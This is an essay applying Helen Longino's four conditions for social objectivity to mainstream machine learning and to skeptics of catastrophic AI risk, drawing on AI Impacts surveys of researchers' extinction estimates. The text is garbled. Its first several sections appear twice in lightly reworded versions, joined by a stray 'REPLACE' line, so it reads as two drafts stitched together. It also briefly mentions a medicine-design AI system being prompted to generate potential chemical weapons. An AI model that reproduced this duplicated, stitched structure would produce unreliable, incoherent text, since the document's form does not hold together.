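# Testing AI risk skeptics and mainstream machine learning for openness to criticism

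## Four tests of whether a research community has earned trust

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Safety researchers, who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, take this possibility seriously. Skeptics argue in public that the risk is negligible, that it is remote, or that the people who warn of it have argued badly. A skeptic may hold one of these positions without the others. The strongest is dismissal, the claim that catastrophic AI risk is negligible or not worth serious attention. Someone who is unsure, or who has read the arguments and remains unpersuaded, does not dismiss the risk in this sense.

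Most people who need a view on this dispute cannot work one out alone. A legislator or a voter cannot check a claim about what a future AI system could do, and would struggle to tell a good objection to it from a bad one. So they must decide whom to trust. The philosopher Helen Longino (2001) points out in *The Fate of Knowledge* that people rely all the time on what mechanics, plumbers, physicians and historians tell them, and build it into the rest of what they believe. According to Axtell (2016) in *Objectivity Rehabilitated*, the traditional theory of knowledge prized what a person finds out directly and treated dependence on other people's word as second best.

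A plumber's customer can soon see whether the leak has stopped, but nobody can check a dismissal of catastrophic AI risk that way, because a decisive refutation would come too late to be useful. Credentials don't settle the matter either, because distinguished computer scientists disagree about it. An outsider can, however, look at how each group treats its critics.

Longino built a theory of objectivity around that question, first in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and then in the later book. In her view, objectivity belongs to communities, and a community is more objective the better it exposes its beliefs to criticism. This is called social objectivity. Critics have often held safety researchers to standards of this kind, and the same standards apply to people who dismiss the danger, whether they work in conference-centred machine learning, other academic fields, or industry and investment.

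### Why a community needs critics who do not share its assumptions

The theory starts from a gap between data and hypotheses, which Longino illustrates with hormones in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. Suppose researchers find that secretion of a particular hormone correlates with a particular kind of behaviour, and conclude that the hormone causes the behaviour. To draw that conclusion from the correlation, they must also assume that hormones drive or regulate the processes in which they occur. Without that assumption, the hormone level could instead be an effect of the behaviour, or a by-product with no influence on it.

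Such premises are background assumptions. Researchers usually do not state them and may not know they hold them. More data of the same kind will not expose them, because researchers would interpret a hundred more correlations the same way. They are exposed when someone who does not share the assumption asks why the hormone should be the cause.

Nobody questions an assumption that everybody in the field shares. Longino adds that in a community with good critical habits, such an assumption may even gain strength because it has persisted where bad ideas usually get caught, although nobody has tested it. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, in which a belief survives criticism from every viewpoint inside the community, from broad justification, in which it also survives criticism from outside.

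### The four conditions

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino lists four features that a research community needs for criticism to improve its beliefs.

The first test is whether the community has publicly recognised venues, such as journals, conference tracks or open review pages, where criticism can appear and other members will notice it. An objection that circulates in private corrects only its recipient. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, reads this as a fairly demanding condition that requires avenues for criticism beyond the journals and conferences that concentrate on new research, and as much esteem for criticism as for original work. Esteem matters because a field that rewards only new results gives its members little reason to spend time looking for errors in old ones.

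The next test is uptake, which means responding to the content of a criticism. Longino says that tolerating dissent is not enough, and that a community's beliefs must change over time in response to the critical discussion within it. If a community printed every objection it received but ignored them all, its background assumptions would be no more exposed to criticism than if it had printed none.

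Critics and their targets also need public standards, meaning criteria for judging claims that both sides recognise and can appeal to, such as agreement with experimental results. Under these standards, members must attend to criticism that bears on the community's aims but may ignore other criticism. Disputants can challenge a standard by appealing to others that they leave unquestioned for the moment. Longino allows anyone to apply the standards, including people who do not share all of them, so an outsider is entitled to run tests like these.

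The last condition is tempered equality of intellectual authority. Qualified people should have their arguments heard, whatever their rank, money or power. If a community agrees because powerful members imposed a belief, or because dissenters could not get in, its agreement is not evidence that the belief has survived criticism. The equality is "tempered" because a person's authority on a subject can still depend on training and past record. Communities usually rely instead on institutional standing, the authority that comes from posts, prizes, employers, funding or publication record, apart from how well a given claim has stood up to testing. Standing has some value, since people often acquire it by having been right, but an outsider cannot use it to tell whether a particular claim has been tested against criticism.

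A community can meet some of these conditions and fail others without its members noticing. *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* (Lee and Schunn, 2011) describes an experiment on peer review by Peters and Ceci (1982), who took articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names, with affiliations to low-prestige institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them. Their usual rejection rate was 80%, but they had accepted these same papers before. Reviewers cited serious methodological flaws and seem to have been unaware that the affiliations had influenced them. The community had a venue for criticism and its reviewers appealed to a public standard, but it lacked equality of authority.

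### What a pass or a fail tells an outsider

If a community does well on all four tests, there is a fair chance that somebody would have found any mistake in its central beliefs that critics could find, published it and forced a response. This gives outsiders a reason to trust the community even when they cannot inspect those beliefs themselves.

Levisohn thinks the theory promises too much. He says a theory is correct because of how the world is, not because we admire an inclusive community. But he allows that an inclusive process may give people confidence they would otherwise lack, especially about matters they have not looked into themselves. Laypeople are in exactly that position, so his objection does not undermine their use of the tests.

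Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, argues that if a belief counts as objective whenever it survives the scrutiny of a diverse group, then objectivity amounts to agreement among peers, who have often agreed on false theories. As Freedman reports it, Longino answers that a community that converges on bad standards will see its results fail, just as reading tea leaves does not cure hunger. Freedman replies that this assumes, without argument, that bad standards reliably lead to failed results. She concludes that the real case for diversity in science is political. Diversity brings a wider range of human needs to bear on research and makes knowledge more democratic, but we cannot count on it to give us a truer picture of the world.

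Freedman is right that there is no guarantee here, but she also grants that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to spot an unwarranted assumption, and a person choosing whom to trust has to rely on probabilities anyway. Her objection is stronger for some subjects than for others. When experiments quickly expose mistakes, a community that passes the tests has been corrected by results as well as by critics. Finding mistakes in a forecast about something that has not happened yet depends mostly on critics, so passing the tests is weaker evidence that the community can be trusted. This applies to forecasts of both catastrophe and safety.

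Failing the tests removes a reason to trust a community, but it doesn't show that the community's beliefs are false. Suppose a guild of bridge builders ignores letters and excludes critics. Its bridges may still be sound, and a traveller may have other reasons to trust them, such as a century without a collapse. If a rival predicts that one of the bridges will fall, the guild's refusal to hear criticism isn't evidence for that prediction. Likewise, if the people who dismiss catastrophic AI risk failed all four tests, that wouldn't make a catastrophe more likely.

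Longino holds that when critics show that an assumption lacks firm support, members of a community need not give it up unless it conflicts with data they accept or with their other aims and commitments. Otherwise, they need only admit that it is contingent and "withdraw excessive confidence". That may be a large concession for people who dismiss AI risk, since confidence is most of what distinguishes them from people who are unpersuaded.

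### Grading uptake

Uptake is the easiest of the four conditions to misjudge. Its demand that beliefs change can sound as if only conceding the criticism counted. Lee and Schunn more sensibly say that a responsive community may produce new data, reasons and arguments as well as modified beliefs. But a looser reading risks counting replies that do not address the criticism at all. The four-grade scale below helps to separate these responses. It was devised for this assessment and is not part of Longino's conditions.

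The examples are invented. A researcher claims that a hormone makes rats aggressive, because aggressive rats have more of it. A critic objects in a journal that fighting might raise the hormone's level.

- Grade 0 is no reply. The researcher publishes the same claim the following year and does not mention the objection.
- Grade 1 is a reply to another claim or to the critic's motives. The researcher answers that the critic has always disliked biological explanations of behaviour.
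- Grade 2 is a reply to the argument. The researcher points out that the hormone rose several days before the fighting began, so the fighting cannot have caused the rise.
- Grade 3 is a stated revision. The researcher writes that the data show only a correlation and withdraws the causal claim.

Grades 2 and 3 both count as full uptake. A reasoned rejection is as good a response as a retraction, and a better one when the critic is mistaken. The scale also doesn't measure who is right, since a reply can address the argument directly and still be wrong. A reply that opens with an insult and then answers the point is still grade 2. Quietly dropping a claim is grade 0, because readers of the original never learn that anything was wrong with it.

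Researchers can't answer every critic, so silence is not always a fault. One purpose of public standards is to establish which criticisms a researcher may leave unanswered. A grade of 0 counts against someone when the objection appeared in a recognised venue and bears on a claim they keep repeating.

The philosopher Justin Biddle argued in 2009 that Longino's account of objectivity requires individuals, not only the community, to respond well to criticism. Eigi (2015), in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity*, sets out Biddle's case before answering it. Biddle takes uptake to require that most members of a community be open to any criticism from any source and ready to question any of their beliefs. He objects that no such people exist, and that if they did, they could criticise their own beliefs fairly and exhaustively without a community. A theory meant to show that objectivity is social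 would then imply that individuals can achieve it on their own.

Eigi has two replies. The first is that even perfectly open-minded people would need other people. The standards for judging a claim shift as a field develops (medical researchers who trained before randomised trials became the norm learned different standards from those who trained later), and an isolated person cannot tell whether they are applying a standard correctly or only seem to be. Other people can also raise objections that we would not think of ourselves. The second reply, which matters more here, is that Longino's norms concern the structure of communities and do not require perfectly open-minded individuals. If someone refuses to modify a claim in response to criticism, somebody else may do so, and the community's knowledge still improves. Stubborn advocates can even be useful, because they make sure that a position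 gets its best defence.

This seems right, though Eigi admits some tension remains, because a community cannot be responsive unless some of its members are. One famous researcher who never concedes a point therefore does not make a whole field unresponsive. An observer should ask whether colleagues took up the criticism, and whether what the field teaches and repeats has changed where it needed to. If colleagues mostly cite the famous researcher, the stubbornness is partly the field's.

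### How long dissidents deserve a hearing

The conditions so far all favour letting critics in, but in some cases that looks like bad advice. Around 2000 the South African president Thabo Mbeki publicly doubted the accepted account of what causes AIDS, which brought new attention to a small number of researchers who denied that HIV was responsible. Mainstream scientists were appalled, because lives depended on prevention and treatment. Mbeki soon backed down, in Levisohn's judgement because of pressure from international agencies rather than argument. Levisohn finds an awkward consequence for Longino's account. If a community loses objectivity by shutting dissenters out, then the theory that HIV causes AIDS would become less objective each time its defenders declined to debate it.

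His own solution is that the mainstream may impose its view because the view is correct, or as correct as science can make it. I suspect most scientists would say the same.

 REPLACE

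## Four tests of whether a research community has earned trust

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Safety researchers take this possibility seriously and work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Skeptics argue in public that the risk is negligible, that it is remote, or that the people who warn of it have argued badly. A skeptic may hold one of these positions without the others. The strongest is dismissal, the claim that the risk is negligible or not worth serious attention. Someone who is unsure, or who has read the arguments and remains unpersuaded, does not dismiss the risk in this sense.

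Most people who need a view on this dispute, such as legislators and voters, cannot check claims about what a future AI system could do and would struggle to tell good objections from bad ones. So they must decide whom to trust. The philosopher Helen Longino (2001), in *The Fate of Knowledge*, points out that people constantly rely on what mechanics, plumbers, physicians and historians tell them, and build it into the rest of what they believe. Philosophers were slow to take this reliance seriously. Axtell (2016), in *Objectivity Rehabilitated*, says the traditional theory of knowledge ranked what people find out directly above what others tell them.

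Nobody can check a dismissal of catastrophic AI risk the way a customer checks whether a plumber has stopped a leak, because a decisive refutation would come too late to be useful. Credentials do not settle the matter either, because there are distinguished computer scientists on both sides. However, an outsider can look at how each group treats its critics.

Longino built a theory of objectivity around that question, first in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and then in the later book. On her view, called social objectivity for short, objectivity belongs to communities, and a community is more objective the better it exposes its beliefs to criticism. Critics have often held safety researchers to standards of this kind, which also apply to people who dismiss the danger, whether they work in conference-centred machine learning, other academic fields, or industry and investment.

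### Why a community needs critics who do not share its assumptions

The theory starts from a gap between data and hypotheses, which Longino illustrates with hormones in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. Suppose researchers find that secretion of a particular hormone is correlated with a particular kind of behaviour, and conclude that the hormone causes the behaviour. The correlation isn't enough to establish this, so they must also assume that hormones drive or regulate the processes in which they occur. Without that assumption, the hormone level could instead be an effect of the behaviour, or a by-product with no influence on it.

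Premises of this sort are background assumptions, which researchers mostly do not state and may not know they hold. They come to light when someone who does not share the assumption asks why the hormone should be the cause. More data of the same kind will not reveal them, because researchers would interpret a hundred more correlations the same way.

A field can be rigorous about everything its members dispute and still never test the assumptions they all share. Longino argues that in a community with good critical habits, such an assumption may even gain strength, because it has survived where critics usually catch bad ideas. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, in which a belief survives criticism from every viewpoint available inside the community, from broad justification, in which it also survives criticism from outside.

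### The four conditions

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino lists four features that a research community needs for criticism to improve its beliefs.

The first test is whether the community has publicly recognised venues, such as journals, conference tracks or open review pages, where criticism can appear and other members will notice it. If an objection circulates only in private, the rest of the community can't learn from it. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, reads this condition as fairly demanding. On his reading, there should be avenues for criticism beyond the journals and conferences that concentrate on new research, and criticism should earn as much esteem as original work. Esteem matters because a field that rewards only new results gives its members little reason to spend a month finding out what is wrong with the old ones.

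The next test is uptake, which means responding to the content of a criticism. Longino says that a community's beliefs must change over time in response to the critical discussion within it, and that tolerating dissent is not enough. If a community published every objection it received but ignored them all, its background assumptions would be as safe from change as if it had published none.

Critics and the people they criticise also need public standards, which are criteria for judging claims that both sides recognise and can appeal to, such as agreement with experimental results. These standards oblige members of the community to attend to criticism that bears on its aims and excuse them from attending to other criticism. Disputants can also challenge a standard by appealing to others that they leave unquestioned for the moment. Longino allows anyone to apply the standards, including people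 who do not share all of them, which is why an outsider is entitled to run tests like these.

The last condition is tempered equality of intellectual authority. Qualified people should get a hearing on their arguments, whatever their rank, money or power. If a community agrees because powerful members imposed a view, or because dissenters could not get in, its agreement is no sign that the belief has survived criticism. The equality is "tempered" because people with different training or past records need not have the same authority on every subject. It usually competes with institutional standing, the authority that comes from posts, prizes, employers, funding or publication record, apart from how well a given claim has stood up to testing. Standing has some value because people often acquire it by having been right, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether a particular claim has faced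 criticism.

A community can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others without any of its members noticing. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, describe an experiment on peer review, the assessment of a paper by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it. Peters and Ceci (1982) took articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and low-prestige affiliations. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them. That is only somewhat higher than the usual rejection rate of 80%, but the same journals had already accepted these papers once. Reviewers cited serious methodological flaws and seem to have been unaware that the affiliation had influenced them. The review process had a venue and a public standard that reviewers appealed to, but it lacked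 equality of authority.

### What a pass or a fail tells an outsider

Suppose a community does well on all four tests. If one of its central beliefs rested on a mistake that critics could find, there is a fair chance that somebody would have found it, published it and forced a response. This gives outsiders who cannot check the belief themselves a reason to trust the community.

Levisohn thinks the theory behind the tests promises too much. He argues that a theory is correct because of the way the world is, not because we admire an inclusive community. But he allows that an inclusive process may give people confidence they would otherwise lack, especially about matters they have not looked into themselves. Laypeople are in that position, so they can still use the tests despite his objection.

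Freedman (2009) argues in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* that if a belief counts as objective whenever it survives the scrutiny of a diverse group, then objectivity amounts to agreement among peers, who have often agreed on false theories. As Freedman reports it, Longino's answer is that a community that converges on bad standards will find its results failing, just as reading tea leaves does not cure hunger. Freedman replies that Longino assumes, without argument, that errors reliably lead to such failures. She concludes that the real case for diversity in science is political. Diversity brings a wider range of human needs to bear on research and makes knowledge more democratic, but it can't be relied on to give a truer picture of the world.

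Freedman is right that there is no guarantee here, but she also grants that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to spot an unwarranted assumption, and a person choosing whom to trust has to rely on probabilities anyway. Her objection is stronger on some subjects than on others. Where experiments quickly expose mistakes, a community that passes the tests has had its beliefs checked by evidence as well as by critics. Forecasts about things that have not happened yet, whether of catastrophe or of safety, have been checked mostly by critics, so passing the tests is a weaker reason to trust them.

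Failing the tests removes one reason to trust a community's beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are false. A guild of bridge builders that answers no letters and admits no critics may still build sound bridges, and travellers may have other reasons to trust them, such as a century without a collapse. The guild's failure also isn't evidence for a rival's prediction that a bridge will fall. Similarly, if the people who dismiss catastrophic AI risk failed all four tests, that would not make a catastrophe more likely.

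Longino holds that members of a community need not give up an assumption merely because critics have shown that it lacks firm support. Unless the assumption conflicts with data they accept, or with their other aims and commitments, they need only admit that it is contingent and "withdraw excessive confidence". That may be a large concession for people who dismiss AI risk, since they differ from people who are unpersuaded mainly in how confident they are.

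### Grading uptake

Uptake is the easiest of the four conditions to misjudge, because its demand that beliefs change can sound as if a community must concede to its critics. Lee and Schunn more sensibly allow a responsive community to produce new data, reasons and arguments as well as modified beliefs. But this looser reading could also count replies that don't address the criticism at all. To separate such replies from real responses, this assessment uses the four-grade scale below, which is not part of Longino's conditions.

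The examples are fictional. A researcher claims that a hormone makes rats aggressive, because aggressive rats have more of it. A critic objects in a journal that fighting might raise hormone levels.

- Grade 0 is no reply. The researcher publishes the same claim the following year and does not mention the objection.
- Grade 1 is a reply to another claim or to the critic's motives. The researcher answers that the critic has always disliked biological explanations of behaviour.
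- Grade 2 is a reply to the argument. The researcher points out that the hormone rose several days before the fighting began, so the fighting cannot have caused the rise.
- Grade 3 is a stated revision. The researcher writes that the data show only a correlation and withdraws the causal claim.

Grades 2 and 3 both count as full uptake. A reasoned rejection is at least as good a response as a retraction, and it is better when the critic is mistaken. The scale doesn't measure who was right, so a reply can address the argument directly and still be wrong. A reply that opens with an insult and then answers the point is still grade 2. Quietly dropping a claim is grade 0, because readers of the original never learn that there was a problem with it.

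Silence is not always a fault, because nobody can answer every critic. Public standards exist partly to identify which criticisms a researcher may leave unanswered. A grade of 0 starts to count against someone when the objection appeared in a recognised venue and bears on a claim they keep repeating.

The philosopher Justin Biddle argued in 2009 that Longino's account needs individuals, not just the community, to respond well to criticism. *On the Social Nature of Objectivity* (Eigi, 2015) sets out his case before answering it. Biddle takes uptake to require that most members of a community be open to any criticism from any source and ready to question any of their beliefs. He objects that real people are not like that. If they were, they could criticise their own beliefs fairly and exhaustively on their own, so a theory meant to show that objectivity is social would imply that it doesn't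 require a community.

Eigi has two replies. The first is that even perfectly open-minded people would need other people. The standards for judging a claim shift as a field develops (medical researchers who trained before randomised trials became the norm learned different standards from those who came after), and an isolated person can't tell whether they are applying a standard correctly or only seem to be. Other people can also surprise us with objections in a way we can't surprise ourselves. Her second reply, which matters more here, is that Longino's norms concern the structure of communities and don't require perfectly open-minded individuals. If someone refuses to modify a claim in response to criticism, somebody else may do so, and the community's knowledge still improves. Stubborn advocates can even be useful, because they make sure that a position gets an earnest defence.

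This seems right, though Eigi admits that some tension remains, because a community cannot be responsive unless some of its members are. So one famous researcher who never concedes a point does not make a whole field unresponsive. An observer should ask whether colleagues took up the criticism and changed what they teach and repeat where needed. If they mostly just cite the famous researcher, the community shares in the stubbornness.

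### How long dissidents deserve a hearing

The conditions so far all favour letting critics in, which in some cases looks like bad advice. Around 2000, the South African president Thabo Mbeki publicly doubted the accepted cause of AIDS, which brought new attention to a few researchers who rejected the mainstream view of HIV's role. Mainstream scientists were alarmed because lives depended on prevention and treatment. Mbeki soon backed down, in Levisohn's judgement because of pressure from international agencies rather than argument. Levisohn draws an awkward consequence from Longino's account. If a community loses objectivity by shutting out dissenters, then the theory that HIV causes AIDS becomes less objective because its defenders refuse to consider the dissidents' views.

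He holds that the mainstream may impose its view because the view is correct, or as correct as science can make it. This does not help outsiders, who look at how the debate is conducted because they cannot tell who is correct. Any community that is sure of itself could also claim the same right to impose its view.

Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, considers the racist scientist, whom Longino's account appears to require communities to cultivate. The common defence of the account is that such people fail the uptake condition. Hicks thinks this defence misses what is objectionable about racist science, and that odious moral views are reason enough to marginalise the people who hold them. Hicks may well be right, but the argument does not apply to the AIDS dissidents or to either side in the dispute over AI, who are accused of getting the facts wrong.

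The four conditions suggest a better answer. Longino rules out arbitrary exclusion, which leaves room for exclusion with a reason. In Levisohn's summary, public standards bind critics as well as researchers. So a community owes a dissident with a relevant argument a public reply that follows standards both sides recognise. If the dissident then repeats the argument without engaging with the reply, the dissident has failed at uptake, and the community may get on with its work until new evidence appears. By this rule, AIDS researchers had to answer each of the dissidents' relevant arguments where the public could read the answer, but they did not have to give the dissidents a permanent place on the programme.

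The rule is open to abuse because it is tempting to claim that someone answered the objection long ago. Readers can guard against this by asking for the reply and reading it.

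## Which claim is being tested, and who holds it

A reader looking for the reply to a criticism first has to know which claim the critic attacked, and in the dispute over AI that is often unclear. Suppose an assessor asks whether "the field" has answered its critics on "AI risk". The field might include a researcher who doubts that language models will ever reason well, an executive who expects regulation to do more damage than AI, and a philosopher who has found a gap in an argument about superintelligence. These people have different critics, and a good reply from one doesn't answer the critics of the other two, so the assessor can reach almost any verdict by choosing whom to quote.

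The term "AI risk" is used just as loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues complain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that people on both sides use different terms interchangeably. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same thing when he criticised the focus on them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, did much the same with "catastrophic risk" and "existential threat".

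The threshold for a catastrophe also varies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about catastrophic outcomes. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), their definition included anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A single hurricane can cause losses that large, so someone could accept every figure in the study and still think that human extinction by AI is a fantasy.

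### Five claims, and which of them dismiss the risk

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists more than thirty objections to worrying about AI. Five claims cover most of what people say against the prospect of catastrophe:

- Current methods will not reach human-level AI.
- Human-level AI is far off.
- Capable AI will be controllable.
- The arguments for catastrophe are weak.
- Attention to catastrophe does harm.

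Someone can doubt current methods and still worry a good deal about AI, since other methods might work. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written papers or preprints on AI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said artificial general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough. Only 7.8% found it "not at all plausible" that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, but most of the respondents who said a breakthrough is needed did not rule out that risk.

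The claim that human-level AI is far off implies that the danger is remote but doesn't settle how large it is. The claim becomes dismissive when someone adds that nobody needs to work on the problem yet. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) attribute a view of this kind to the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who considers the future too uncertain for such concerns to mean much and prefers to work on immediate problems. They reply that safety methods could take even longer to develop than the AI itself. This is a fair answer to the advice to wait, even if human-level AI is far off.

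The claim that AI can be controlled comes closest to dismissing catastrophic risk. If people can always correct an AI system or switch it off, the risk of permanently losing control is negligible. But an AI system that obeys its users will also obey those who want to kill people. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers easily got a system built for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. So anyone who dismisses catastrophic AI risk because AI can be controlled also has to explain why nobody will use controllable AI to cause mass death.

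A weak argument for catastrophe is not evidence of safety. Skeptics who dismiss the risk because the arguments for it are weak must also assume that a danger with no good argument for it deserves a negligible probability. This assumption about the burden of proof may be right, but critics can attack it separately from the claim that the arguments are weak.

The claim that attention to AI catastrophe does harm has a mild form, that catastrophe gets too much attention, and a strong form, that it deserves no serious attention. Only the strong form counts as dismissal. Swoboda and colleagues examine the usual argument for the claim, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today by attracting investment and letting technology executives dominate policy. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and suggest that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise of both.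 This argument concerns the effects of talking about extinction, not how likely extinction is.

In practice, speakers combine the claims. Swoboda and colleagues quote an April 2024 interview with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in which she made three of them. She estimated the risk, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She made a version of the controllability claim when she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She also made the claim about harm, objecting that the idea of AI destroying humanity takes attention away from more important things. If a critic argued that a system could understand human values and still not act on them, and a defender answered that extinction is a distraction from bias and privacy, the answer would be grade 1 on the scale of uptake because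 it replies to a different claim.

### Three communities and how they speak

Conference-centred machine learning consists of the researchers who build and study learning systems and publish mainly at conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the top conferences. These researchers publish their technical claims in peer-reviewed papers, but their opinions about catastrophe mostly reach the public through interviews, panels and surveys. This is changing, though. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions that ICML 2026 had a workshop on AI systems that improve themselves.

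Academic critics work in philosophy, linguistics and the social sciences as well as computer science. Swoboda and colleagues found that most of the criticism appears in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that very little scholarly work develops it systematically.

Industry and investor commentators speak at summits, to journalists and in their own posts, without peer review. For example, when Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, he argued that the current problems of AI deserve our full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions about it.

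Some people belong to all three communities. Ng has been a Stanford professor, a company founder and an investor. An outsider should therefore judge what checks a claim has faced by where the speaker made it, because a professor's remark in a podcast has had no more review than an investor's.

### Whether mainstream machine learning dismisses the risk

One of the objections on Yampolskiy's list is that most AI researchers are not worried. Surveys can test that.

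The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project with ties to the safety community. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, and offered to pay them to take part. About 15% did, or 2,778 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025.

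One random group of survey respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Two other random groups answered variants of the question, one about extinction through human inability to control AI and the other about the next 100 years. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In a separate question for everyone, 58% put at least a 5% chance on "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction.

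AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses from 19,874 addresses, a rate of 10%, and had 1,580 respondents left after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

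The doubling of the median overstates how much the answers changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the sample says 10% or more. In the three versions from 2023 combined, about 47% did, so a shift of four or five points was enough to double the median. Some of that shift may come from a change in who replied, since the response rate fell by a third.

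The field doesn't appear to dismiss catastrophic risk in either survey. Someone who puts a 5% chance on human extinction doesn't consider it negligible. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and even that group must include people who said 2% or 3%.

In a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. This is some evidence on the other side, because denying that a catastrophe is even plausible comes close to dismissing the risk. Only 327 of 6,323 researchers took part, the survey predates ChatGPT, and the question doesn't cover people using AI as a weapon. Still, the result is a reason not to treat machine learning researchers as sharing one opinion.

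Dismissal can also mean thinking the risk isn't worth serious attention, and the answers on that are more mixed. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54% of respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. And 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

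O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. According to Portfolio, this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone can consider an extreme risk real and still worry more about other things from day to day. That seems right, since 72% of respondents in the 2024 survey wanted more AI safety research, and the typical respondent apparently thinks the risk is real but that other people should work on it.

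*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether self-improving AI is possible and about its risks.

### Silent researchers and sensitive questions

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, roughly 1,570 published researchers, about 8% of those invited, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This refutes the claim that nobody in the field is worried. But most of those invited never answered, so concluding that most of the field thinks this way requires assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents.

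AI Impacts gives several reasons to think they do. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit when they reached the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as the rest, 5%.

This last result is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure, but weaker evidence about researchers who find the whole subject silly and deleted the email. A vague invitation reduces self-selection by opinion, but some recipients will have recognised the organisers or followed the links to earlier surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons. Only twelve answered, which is too few to estimate anything from. Two of them cited harm they expected such research to do.

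Self-selection can badly distort a survey when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience who, before the event began, answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%. The organisers had changed the wording and asked people to pick a range instead of giving a number, and AI had advanced since 2023, but much of the difference from the 2023 result probably comes from who chose to attend an event on extinction.

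The wording of a survey question can change the forecast even when the sample stays the same. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, and the date was 2098. A commentator can therefore cite the survey to argue either that researchers think human-level AI is close or that they think it is far off.

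The extinction questions have a similar problem. In 2023, respondents gave higher probabilities for AI causing extinction through loss of control than for AI causing extinction in general, even though the first is included in the second and so cannot be more likely.

The most damaging result comes from Karger and colleagues (2023). They told one group of respondents about low-probability events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than other respondents' estimates. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would have typed 0% or 1%, and that the many answers above 10% are hard to explain as failed attempts to express tiny numbers. This reply addresses the argument, but it does not show that 5% is a stable belief. Repeating the experiment on machine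 learning researchers would be a better test.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues more broadly that the framing of the 2023 questions exaggerates the danger. Answers given in words at least avoid the problem with small numbers. In 2024, 46% of respondents said that powerful AI with badly set goals deserves substantial or extreme concern. Though not a majority, that is far too many people to say that the field dismisses the risk.

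Organisations also make errors when they report results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the difference, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

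### When a field's record supports a claim

When a machine learning paper claims that a new algorithm labels images with fewer errors than the old one, reviewers can examine the method, other groups can run the code on the same images, and rivals have a strong incentive to beat the score. Conferences may review the paper well or badly, but the claim still faces a definite test. A good record with such claims gives outsiders a reason to trust the next one. The scope problem is that this record supports a claim about catastrophe only if that claim went through the same checks.

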